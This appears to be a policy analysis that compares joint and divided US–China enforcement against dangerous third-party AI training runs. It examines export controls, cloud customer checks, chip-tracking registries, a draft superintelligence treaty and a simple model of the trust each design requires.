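# Dividing AI enforcement between rival powers by bloc

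## What it means to divide AI enforcement by bloc

Under divided enforcement, the United States and China each stop dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) projects inside their own bloc and run no operations together. A bloc, or sphere, is a superpower and the states, firms and supply chains over which it has decisive leverage. Neither bloc has a fixed membership list, but the US-led Pax Silica group and the World AI Cooperation Organization that China promotes show roughly who belongs to each. Under the alternative, joint enforcement, the two rivals share intelligence, inspections, decisions or operations.

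Both designs deal with third-party projects, which are AI projects that both superpowers might want stopped and that are run by someone other than their governments or leading firms. The developer could be a start-up in Europe, a state laboratory in the Gulf or a criminal group with rented hardware. A model that can break into well-defended networks or help a novice make a pathogen can harm people far from where it was trained, because a trained model is a file that anyone with a copy and the right machines can run anywhere.

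American and Chinese officials could both want a project to end, but each could suspect the other of wanting something more. Chinese inspectors in a Japanese data centre would see a lot besides the project they came for, and Beijing may see an American request to close a laboratory in a country close to China as an attempt to cripple a competitor. Joint operations need a fair amount of trust, which here means the probability that one side assigns to the other keeping its commitments. Dividing the work is appealing because it might require less trust.

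This form of divided enforcement combines related proposals, including a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and the idea of "AI safety in parallel". The United States and China already do something similar with drugs, where the United States relies on Chinese regulators to control Chinese exporters. After the two presidents met in September 2026, the US government welcomed China's decision to put export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

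### One project under both designs

Suppose both superpowers have accepted a common limit on the size of training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, although in reality they have not. A firm in a state allied with the United States rents 20,000 advanced AI chips from a local cloud company, which owns data centres and charges customers by the hour to use its machines. The firm plans to train a model for a hundred days and exceed the limit.

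The usual measure of such a run is compute, the processing power that goes into training or running AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. A chip of the class of Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so the whole run comes to

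20,000 × (0.4 × 10^15) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 7 × 10^25 operations.

That is seven times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, the firm would pay about $96 million. The machines would draw about 30 megawatts, and a project of that size is hard to hide from the owner of the data center.

Under joint enforcement, either side may find the run first. Suppose a Chinese intelligence officer hears of it from an employee of the firm. The officer's service passes the report to a joint cell of American and Chinese analysts, and the Americans ask how the Chinese know. The two governments then decide together whether the run breaks the ceiling, which in practice gives each a veto. If they agree that it does, a mixed team visits the data centre with the host government's consent, reads the machines'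 logs and watches the cloud company shut the job down. China learns whatever the Americans learn, including a good deal about how an American ally's data centre works and who else rents space in it.

Under divided enforcement, the United States handles the same run from start to finish. US officials may hear of it from the cloud company, the ally's regulator or their own intelligence services, and they alone judge whether it breaks the ceiling. If it does, they press the ally's government to send its own inspectors to the firm, or they warn the cloud company that it will get no more American chips until it cancels the contract. Chinese officials take no part. They may afterwards receive a short notice giving the run's approximate size, the country and the date it was stopped, or they may receive nothing. The arrangement by itself gives them no way to check whether a notice is accurate or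 whether silence means there was nothing to report. If the firm had set up in a state that depends on Chinese clouds and chips, the two governments would swap roles.

The Chinese officer's tip poses a problem for this design. China could send the Americans a bare warning without sources. This would still fit divided enforcement because the Americans would decide and act alone, whereas a standing exchange of evidence would make the arrangement a joint one. But China could also withhold the tip to protect the employee, and the run may well finish before anyone in Washington hears of it.

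Changing the details of the story raises other difficulties. If the firm also builds models for the US armed forces, American officials may find reasons to conclude that the run falls just under the ceiling. This would be light policing, which means enforcing agreed limits on one's own bloc less strictly than one wants the rival to enforce them on its own. If half of the 20,000 chips are in a data centre in China's bloc, the run is a cross-border project, one whose developers, chips, cloud or model weights lie in more than one bloc, and neither superpower has power over all of it. If the host country is a swing state, one that has useful AI resources, deals with both superpowers and belongs to neither bloc, it is not obvious which superpower should police the firm.

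### Developers, clouds and chips

To enforce limits on an AI project, a government or other enforcer has to control something the project needs, which could be data, algorithms, electricity, skilled people or compute. Data and algorithms are hard to control because people can copy them and send them abroad in an afternoon. Electricity is hard to restrict because it has many other uses, although an unexplained load of 30 megawatts is a useful clue. That leaves the people who build the model, the machines they build it on and the company that houses the machines.

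The developer is the best source on what a training run is for. Twenty thousand chips look much the same from outside whether they are training a forbidden model or a permitted one, but the firm's plans, code and test results show the difference. A government with jurisdiction over the firm can demand those records, question the staff, order the work to stop and prosecute if it continues. It can do very little once the staff have left its jurisdiction, and a handful of people with the right knowledge can move quickly.

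The cloud company matters most for fast enforcement because it can end a customer's access within minutes. It knows who is paying, for how many chips and for how long. It may also be able to recognise a large training run without reading the customer's data, because training a big model on one site keeps thousands of chips in constant communication, while answering users' questions splits into many small, mostly separate jobs. The obvious way to evade a cloud rule is to rent from several companies under several names, so the rule works only if the companies check who their customers are and someone compares the companies' records.

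Chips are expensive physical goods made in very few factories, so a government that controls a step in making them can refuse to supply a buyer long before any training begins. Refusing an export licence today doesn't stop a cloud company from using the 20,000 chips already in its data centre, but the company knows it will want replacements and newer models later. Chip controls therefore mostly limit what a country can build in a few years' time and serve as a threat to its cloud companies now.

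These methods suit large training runs but are much less effective for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer who starts from such a model skips the large run that produced it and may need only a few chips to adapt it or remove its safeguards, so the developer looks like an ordinary customer to a cloud company. An enforcer can prevent a release, but once a model is released in one bloc, its original developer cannot recall it, and the other bloc is exposed to it however well it polices its own firms.

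### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2026, the two governments agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other when something goes wrong. Nothing they announced that year amounts to an enforcement agreement of either kind.

The talks grew out of President Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May, the first by a US president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). The two sides agreed there to open a new round of discussions on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chow also cited former officials who said Washington stood to gain insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

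The summit's new Board of Trade deals in "non-sensitive goods", which excludes advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls, according to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations. Chip policy still changed in these months, as part of a wider easing of tensions. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor described the United States relaxing some controls on AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, while China suspended its own controls on rare earths until November. This is a warning sign for enforcement, because if chip controls tighten and loosen with the trade relationship, a cloud company that receives a threat about its supply has some reason to wait for the next summit.

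Economic officials have led the AI talks so far. The talks began in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng to discuss trade and AI, as Reuters reported in *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI and said it was part of the regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

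The presidents met at the White House later that week and disagreed in public. Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump had already written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026).

The summit's written statements on AI were short. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (super intelligence is the Trump administration's term for AI), with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. The Chinese government's version is almost the same, with "AI" for "SI" and the exchange due "in November" (both versions appear in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both describe the dialogue's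 purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Within days, each side had stated the limits of its interest. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China would keep up the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua reported in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI at all, because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He might still be willing to police an American bloc alone, but his complaint was about burdens on US firms, and divided enforcement would also require limits for each side to enforce,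 which could burden those firms too.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let either government alert the other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

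Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, amid new friction over US chip restrictions (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They discussed AI, and Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to the aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it.

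It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange due that month. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and the means of communication (Phoenix (凤凰网), *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026), so the two governments may count the summit week as that exchange. If so, the only public result on AI is Trump's undefined phrase, which comes second-hand.

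Even a working incident channel would do little about the imagined training run. The channel Bessent described would carry prompt warnings about serious incidents involving each side's own models. The firm with 20,000 chips is neither American nor Chinese, and there is no incident to report until its model does some damage. The September announcements would not require an American official who knew about the run to stop it or to tell Beijing that it existed.

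## What each superpower can control in its own bloc

Each government could put heavy pressure on an AI project in its own bloc, but mostly with powers it created for other purposes. American export controls exist mainly to keep advanced chips from China, and China's registration rules for AI models grew out of its controls on online speech. By late 2026 neither country had a national law meant to stop a dangerous training run.

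### Developers

An American company needs no federal licence to train an AI model, and the federal government has mostly asked developers to cooperate. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 encourages developers of advanced models to give access to the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

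National security agencies decide which models the order covers by running a classified test of hacking ability, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office. The test is secret because a published threshold could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of which agencies handle AI in each country. In September, a coalition of advocates was still asking Trump to publish the framework behind the order (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

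The order would do little about the imagined run on 20,000 chips, even if the firm were American and chose to take part. A model that is 30 days from release has already finished most of its training, and a developer that plans to keep its model private has no release date.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, covers training. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should test whether that monitoring works. An outside auditor then checks the controls again, and an independent board committee receives reports from all of them.

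The companies accepted the accord's first deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

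The accord's commitments are all voluntary. According to Mascellino, Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly. The accord also leaves out companies that enforcement across a bloc would need to cover, such as start-ups in allied countries, which have made no commitments to the White House.

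Compulsory rules may come later, though officials have shown little sign of introducing them. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). At its first official meeting on 15 October, the members began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. They are building a system for companies to report breaches and hacks, and they warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they discussed no new laws or rules. Some US states have their own AI safety laws, which the administration regards as a burden. Trump signed an order in December 2025 to protect companies from "varying State laws",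 according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Export law gives American officials more force. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used its export regulations to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Fable 5, because foreign adversaries might get around its safeguards (reported by Asia Society). *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy 2026) calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime", in which officials decide which models to release to the public, which to ban and which to restrict to approved users. These rules let officials stop an American company from spreading a model, but the company can still train it and use it with American staff.

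It is less clear that export law could reach a model that a foreign start-up trained at home. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export category for the weights of advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training). The category included some weights that developers abroad produced on American-controlled chips. It applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, so the imagined run, at 7 × 10^25, would have been just below the threshold. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials who want to restrict a model now presumably have to do so case by case.

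A Chinese company must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it offers a chatbot or similar service to the public. Developers of large language models must also complete a security assessment. Asia Society describes this process as the main way generative AI services get clearance. The CAC can keep a product off the Chinese market without anyone else's agreement.

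The registration rules also have gaps. Since August 2023 they have applied to services for the public in mainland China but not to research or internal use, so a laboratory can train a model without registering it. Reviewers look largely at what a model will write, including on politics. MacCarthy thinks China could easily adapt these reviews to safety. That seems right for the procedure, but reviewers who can check a chatbot's answers about Tiananmen Square do not necessarily know how to test whether it can help make a pathogen. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese standards bodies released in September 2025, does cover biological misuse and loss of control, and it grades risks.

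China may also be changing its policy on open-weight models. MacCarthy wrote in July 2026 that the government was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, with access only for approved users. If so, Beijing could control access to future models, which it can no longer do for those its companies have already released openly. The evidence is thin, because this is one opinion article and Chinese companies have mostly released their models openly. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counted twelve Chinese organisations that had trained a model with at least 500 billion parameters by September 2026, all of which had released at least one such model openly. It also counted six US developers of models that large, four of which kept them closed. Both accounts may be true, because a Chinese rule could apply only to the next and strongest models.

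Chinese officials have more authority over a developer than American officials do, but the same figures suggest that they have twice as many large developers to watch.

### Clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took nearly 82 per cent of the cloud infrastructure revenue that US providers collected in the second quarter of 2025, according to Jernite and colleagues. To have most of the American cloud industry look for a certain kind of customer, Washington would need to persuade only these three companies, which could search their data centres in allied countries as well as at home.

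US law on checking cloud customers has been weak. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule, and on his first day back in office Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind its reporting requirement. The department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had also advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company that could not legally ship a chip to a Chinese customer could therefore let the same customer use the chip over the internet.

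BIS narrowed that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their use changes, and a data-centre owner cannot escape it by spreading a customer's work over linked sites, as Morrison Foerster explain.

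The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 manages about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At the efficiency assumed for the imagined run, 760 such chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in a hundred days. That is roughly a quarter of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so American officials have set their own threshold low enough to cover fairly modest training runs.

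The imagined firm rents 26 times as many chips, but the rule would not apply to it because it is headquartered in an allied country. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. What a customer is training does not affect whether the rule applies. To use the rule for divided enforcement, the United States would have to add a second trigger based on the size or purpose of the training run, and cloud companies would have to find out much more about each customer than where its parent company is based.

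Still, the rule contains a useful precedent for the threat that Washington would make to the imagined firm's cloud company. Data centres that were already supplying significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

The Chinese state owns part of the country's cloud industry. China Telecom and China Mobile, both state-owned, together had 21.7 per cent of the domestic market in the second quarter of 2025, while the top three providers, led by the private company Alibaba, had 52 per cent. According to Jernite and colleagues, state-owned assets commissions manage the state's shares and influence these companies as a shareholder would. The state can therefore put pressure on them without issuing a regulation. Private providers face less of this pressure but still answer to the police ministry, which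 regulates the security of company networks.

China also wants more foreign customers on these machines. Its privacy rules exempt foreign data that a company brings into China for processing and then sends out again, which Jernite and colleagues interpret as an attempt to make the country an offshore computing hub. Chinese police can reach any training run that a foreign developer carries out in China. Alibaba and Huawei also run data centres in South-East Asia, the Gulf and Latin America. Their head offices would probably obey an order from Beijing to cut off a customer there, although the host government might object.

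### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The AI Diffusion Rule would have expanded these restrictions into a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. A small group of close allies could have bought chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced limits on how many they could buy, and countries under arms embargoes would likely have been refused. These tiers were the nearest thing to a legal definition of an American bloc, but the United States dropped the rule after American companies and allied governments protested.

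The present system is patchier. Sellers need a licence to export chips to several groups of countries that American officials regard as security or arms-control risks. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sold there might be sent on to China, though buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports (Morrison Foerster). Close allies such as Japan and Germany are not on these lists.

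Because of this omission, the US government would have no pending licence to hold back if the local cloud company were in Japan. It would have to create a restriction, for example by telling Nvidia that sales to this customer now need a licence or by putting the customer on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. The law allows either to be done quickly, but both would be hostile steps against a company in a friendly country. American officials would probably call the Japanese government first, and with a close ally that may well be enough.

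Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law also covers chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. The rule applies to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, because its factories contain American tools. The November rule keeps this worldwide scope for advanced chips. A chip factory must treat an advanced processor from a designer the US government has not approved as a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, and the November rule gives it fewer ways to do so.

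ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the smallest circuits, is further up the same supply chain. It builds the light source for its most advanced machines in California, which gives American officials legal leverage, but the Dutch government licenses exports from the Netherlands. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that the controls depend on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Those governments cooperate because they share some of the American worry about China and value the alliance. They might not help as readily against a start-up in France, for example.

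Officials have trouble locating chips once they leave the factory. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended looking into location checks on advanced chips, and members of Congress introduced a bill that year to require them. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November rule does not include a location requirement.

China's chip industry gives Beijing plenty of control at home. The city of Hefei owns 36.8 per cent of CXMT, a memory-chip maker that was China's most valuable listed company by September 2026, and public bodies together own about half of it, according to Jernite and colleagues. Abroad, a threat from Beijing to stop chip deliveries would worry few foreign cloud companies for now, because China has had few AI chips to withhold. In June 2025 the US export controls chief told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at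 most 200,000 that year and that nearly all would go to customers in China. That is an adversary's estimate, and output has probably grown since, but 200,000 chips would fill only ten data centres of the size in the example.

### A chain of custody for one bloc

Belfield has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, a system for tracking chips that could be run by one bloc alone. He models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under his plan, countries would get large numbers of advanced chips only if they met the safety standards of a new international AI agency. He thought this agency would more likely consist of US allies than include China, so the plan is a fair blueprint for enforcement in the American bloc.

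The plan has four phases. In the first, every advanced AI chip gets a unique identity number, and producers and sellers report each transfer to a registry, from the factory to the chip's destruction. Belfield thinks that reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. Governments would also share rough figures on large data centres and cloud jobs in their territory.

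In the second phase, the last registered holder is responsible for a missing chip, so every company in the chain has a reason to be careful about its buyers. Auditors visit factories and data centres at random to check whether the chips are at their registered locations.

They would not need to check very many. Suppose the owner of a data centre with 20,000 registered chips has secretly sold 1,000 of them, or 5 per cent. If an auditor picks 60 identity numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

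1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent.

If the owner has sold only 200 chips, the auditor needs to check about 300 for the same chance. This estimate holds only if the registry is complete and the owner cannot influence which chips the auditor picks.

In the third phase, manufacturers could build chips that answer a coded message from a trusted server, and the delay would show roughly how far away the chip is. Belfield estimates that the delay would be a few microseconds longer for a chip in China than for one in Europe, but this is too low. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an extra 7,000 kilometres adds around 70 milliseconds to a round trip. The longer delay makes the check easier than he suggests. A cheat could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but could not make it seem closer without extracting its secret key, because no signal travels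 faster than light.

Other chip features would let a government intervene as well as monitor. Limits on the connections between chips would stop a buyer from joining thousands of them into one training cluster. A chip could also require a regularly renewed certificate and slow down or stop without it. The American government, or whoever issued the certificates, could then end the imagined training run remotely. It could also switch off a hospital's computers in a trade dispute, so allies would have to trust it never to do that.

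In the last phase, members would withhold advanced chips from any state that does not meet the agency's safety standards. As with any chip control, the pressure would build only as the state's existing hardware aged. Belfield expects members to enforce the rule out of self-interest, since they would not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercuts their own safety laws.

The plan's great advantage is that few companies make the necessary parts. Many steps in AI chip production have one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 for the goods that nuclear exporters control. When Belfield wrote, all the critical suppliers were in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China could keep a similar registry of Huawei's chips and would have even fewer companies to supervise, though each bloc would lose track of chips smuggled into the other.

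Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would reward smugglers and anyone who can train a good model with fewer chips, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent a division between states that may have advanced AI and those that may not. He also assumes that the strongest models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. Jernite and colleagues point out that Chinese developers generally spend less on training for similar benchmark results, so a determined developer may already need fewer chips than one would expect from the leading American models. Belfield also warns that building such institutions may take years or decades.

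### How far the orders reach abroad

Beijing can probably stop a domestic project faster than Washington can, but the United States has much more power abroad because foreign companies need American technology to make or buy the best chips. In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) even claimed authority over Chinese chips, warning that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could break US export law because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to produce them.

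Beijing has tried to build a similar power from its dominance in rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic components. In October 2025 the commerce ministry announced that some goods made outside China would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Uses in advanced chips would be reviewed case by case. Within weeks, China suspended the measure for a year as part of a truce with the United States, so there is little evidence of how foreign companies would respond. The threat is serious for a chipmaker, but it is a poor way to stop a single training run, because a cloud company that rents out finished machines may not need any rare earths that year.

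China has more control over companies with Chinese roots. The commerce ministry can use export controls when a company moves technology out of the country, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has intervened when AI firms tried to restructure overseas, according to Asia Society. Founders with family, staff or assets in China have good reason to comply. A foreign developer with no such ties, using Nvidia chips in a local data centre, could mostly ignore Beijing unless the host government helped Beijing.

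Open-weight models widen the difference. Foreign companies like Chinese models partly because nobody can switch them off, and the American order on Fable 5 made this more attractive. MacCarthy argued that it will be hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models when American ones "might vanish overnight". Beijing gains users this way but can't control what they do. Washington has power over models and chips, but each time it uses that power, it gives its allies another reason to find a different supplier.

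A division of labour based on what each side can enforce would therefore be lopsided. China would police its own territory, Chinese firms abroad and perhaps a few states that depend heavily on it. The United States would police most of the places where a third party could find 20,000 advanced chips.

### Nobody is clearly in charge of testing models

A government with enough power over a project still has to decide whether the project is dangerous. Asia Society concludes that neither superpower has one body clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. It calls this an "expertise-authority gap" because the people who know how to test a model are not the ones with the authority to give orders.

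Among American agencies, CAISI has the most experience with general testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate models, but it cannot block a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had once worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the office to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented the executive order. The National Security Agency has more influence and deep knowledge of hacking. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. No agency combines these skills with the power to stop a model.

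Asia Society's analysis came before the Super Intelligence Force, which does give a political body responsibility for the problem. Clayton can convene the agencies, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is responsible for the reporting system. But so far the members have commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and have not taken over any testing. The November chip rule suggests that responsibility is still split among agencies. BIS issued the rule and will enforce it, but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

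Responsibility for AI is similarly divided in China. The CAC clears models for public use, the industry ministry works on standards, the planning agency handles data centres, and the police and state security ministries know about cyberattacks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes take for a Chinese CAISI, is a network of institutes. It does no testing itself, although some members do, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Asia Society found that Chinese testers have less contact with developers than CAISI has with American ones. The diplomats who speak for China on AI cannot give orders to any of these ministries. One possible advantage is that an alarming assessment could reach China's top leaders quickly, because the CAC answers to a party commission on which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence.

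How much this matters depends on the limit the two sides adopt. Officials enforcing a ceiling on the size of training runs mainly need to count chips and days, which a competent export-control office could learn to do. A ban on models that can help make a pathogen requires someone to test the model and defend the verdict if the developer objects. Under divided enforcement each government makes that judgement alone, so a weak tester on one side gets no help from the other. If China warned Washington about the imagined run, the warning could plausibly go to Clayton, the Treasury, the Commerce Department or the National Security Agency, and each could reasonably expect another to deal with it.

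## How much trust the division saves

To enforce limits on AI jointly, each rival has to share its intelligence with the other, open its data centres to it, and give it a say in choosing targets and using force. An American official who shares a tip has to trust Chinese officers not to hunt for the source, and an official who receives one has to trust that it isn't a trick to get a competitor closed down. Each government has to trust that the other's inspectors will look only for the forbidden project, and that the other won't use its veto to protect a friendly firm. If the two carry out a raid or cyberattack on a data centre in a third country, each also has to trust the other to stop once the project has stopped.

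Divided enforcement removes most of these worries. Each side mainly has to trust that the other will shut down dangerous projects within its own bloc. How much trust this saves depends on what each side would lose if the other failed to do so.

### A joint design in detail

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that shows how much the two sides might have to share. The treaty aims to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would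 probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty's coalition, led by both superpowers, would therefore have to stop third parties too.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and smaller ones are free. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the imagined firm's 20,000 chips perform about 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so the firm would reach the two thresholds after

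10^22 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1,250 seconds, or about 21 minutes, and

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours.

The full hundred-day run would be about 70 times over the ceiling.

If the firm settled for a run in the middle band, its government would have to report the run in advance to a new technical body and give that body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would then both have to approve the run in writing at the data centre, and either could refuse or demand changes. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, but they can remember what they read, and training code is among the most valuable things an AI company owns.

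Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Members would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. The limit is low so that nobody can train much outside the system. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. On-site inspectors in the declared facilities could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a customer's jobs to check what the chips had done. The Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, might also be able to disable chips remotely. Military and other sensitive sites could admit fewer foreigners and rely more on automated checks, although other members might think this unfair.

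The council would at first have only two members, the United States and China. It would act only if both agreed, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. This would protect each superpower from the other, but a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice) would also need the council's consent, so either country could block a visit to one of its own data centres. Even with this much shared control, each side would still have to trust the other not to use its veto to avoid inspection.

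The two governments would also receive everything the technical body learns, unfiltered. This would give each rival a lot of information, including a regularly updated register of every large cluster, with locations, chip types and serial numbers.

The provisions on force probably need the most trust. A member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These are a last resort except in emergencies, and the attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. A member can act alone, and the others promise not to retaliate. Washington would have to accept a Chinese attack on a data centre in an allied country if the attack met the treaty's conditions. The council reviews each action afterwards,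 but under the consensus rule a superpower could presumably block a finding against itself.

Some work under the draft stays separate, since each superpower keeps its own intelligence effort and members may choose how far to help one another find projects in countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues wanted each side to give up as little independence as possible. They acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information, that the United States would lose its lead in AI, and that no government was ready to sign such a treaty in 2025.

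### When a government would join

A simple model shows how to compare the two designs. A government thinks its rival will do what it has undertaken to do with probability *p*, which is its level of trust. It gains *B* if the rival performs and loses *L* if the rival doesn't. If it stays out, it gets 0. It should join when

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* ≥ 0, or *p* ≥ *L* / (*B* + *L*).

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the gains and losses. Suppose that joint enforcement is worth 10 if it works, because the two sides pool their tips and their influence over firms and host countries. If the rival cheats, a government loses 15, because the project survives and the rival has learned about the government's sources and data centres. Divided enforcement gains less, say 6, because each side misses some projects that the other could have told it about. But if the rival cheats, the government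 loses only 2, because it has closed some projects in its own bloc for little return.

| Arrangement | *B* | *L* | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint enforcement | 10 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Divided enforcement | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Divided, with a larger loss | 6 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Divided, with large gaps | 1.3 | 2 | about 0.60 |

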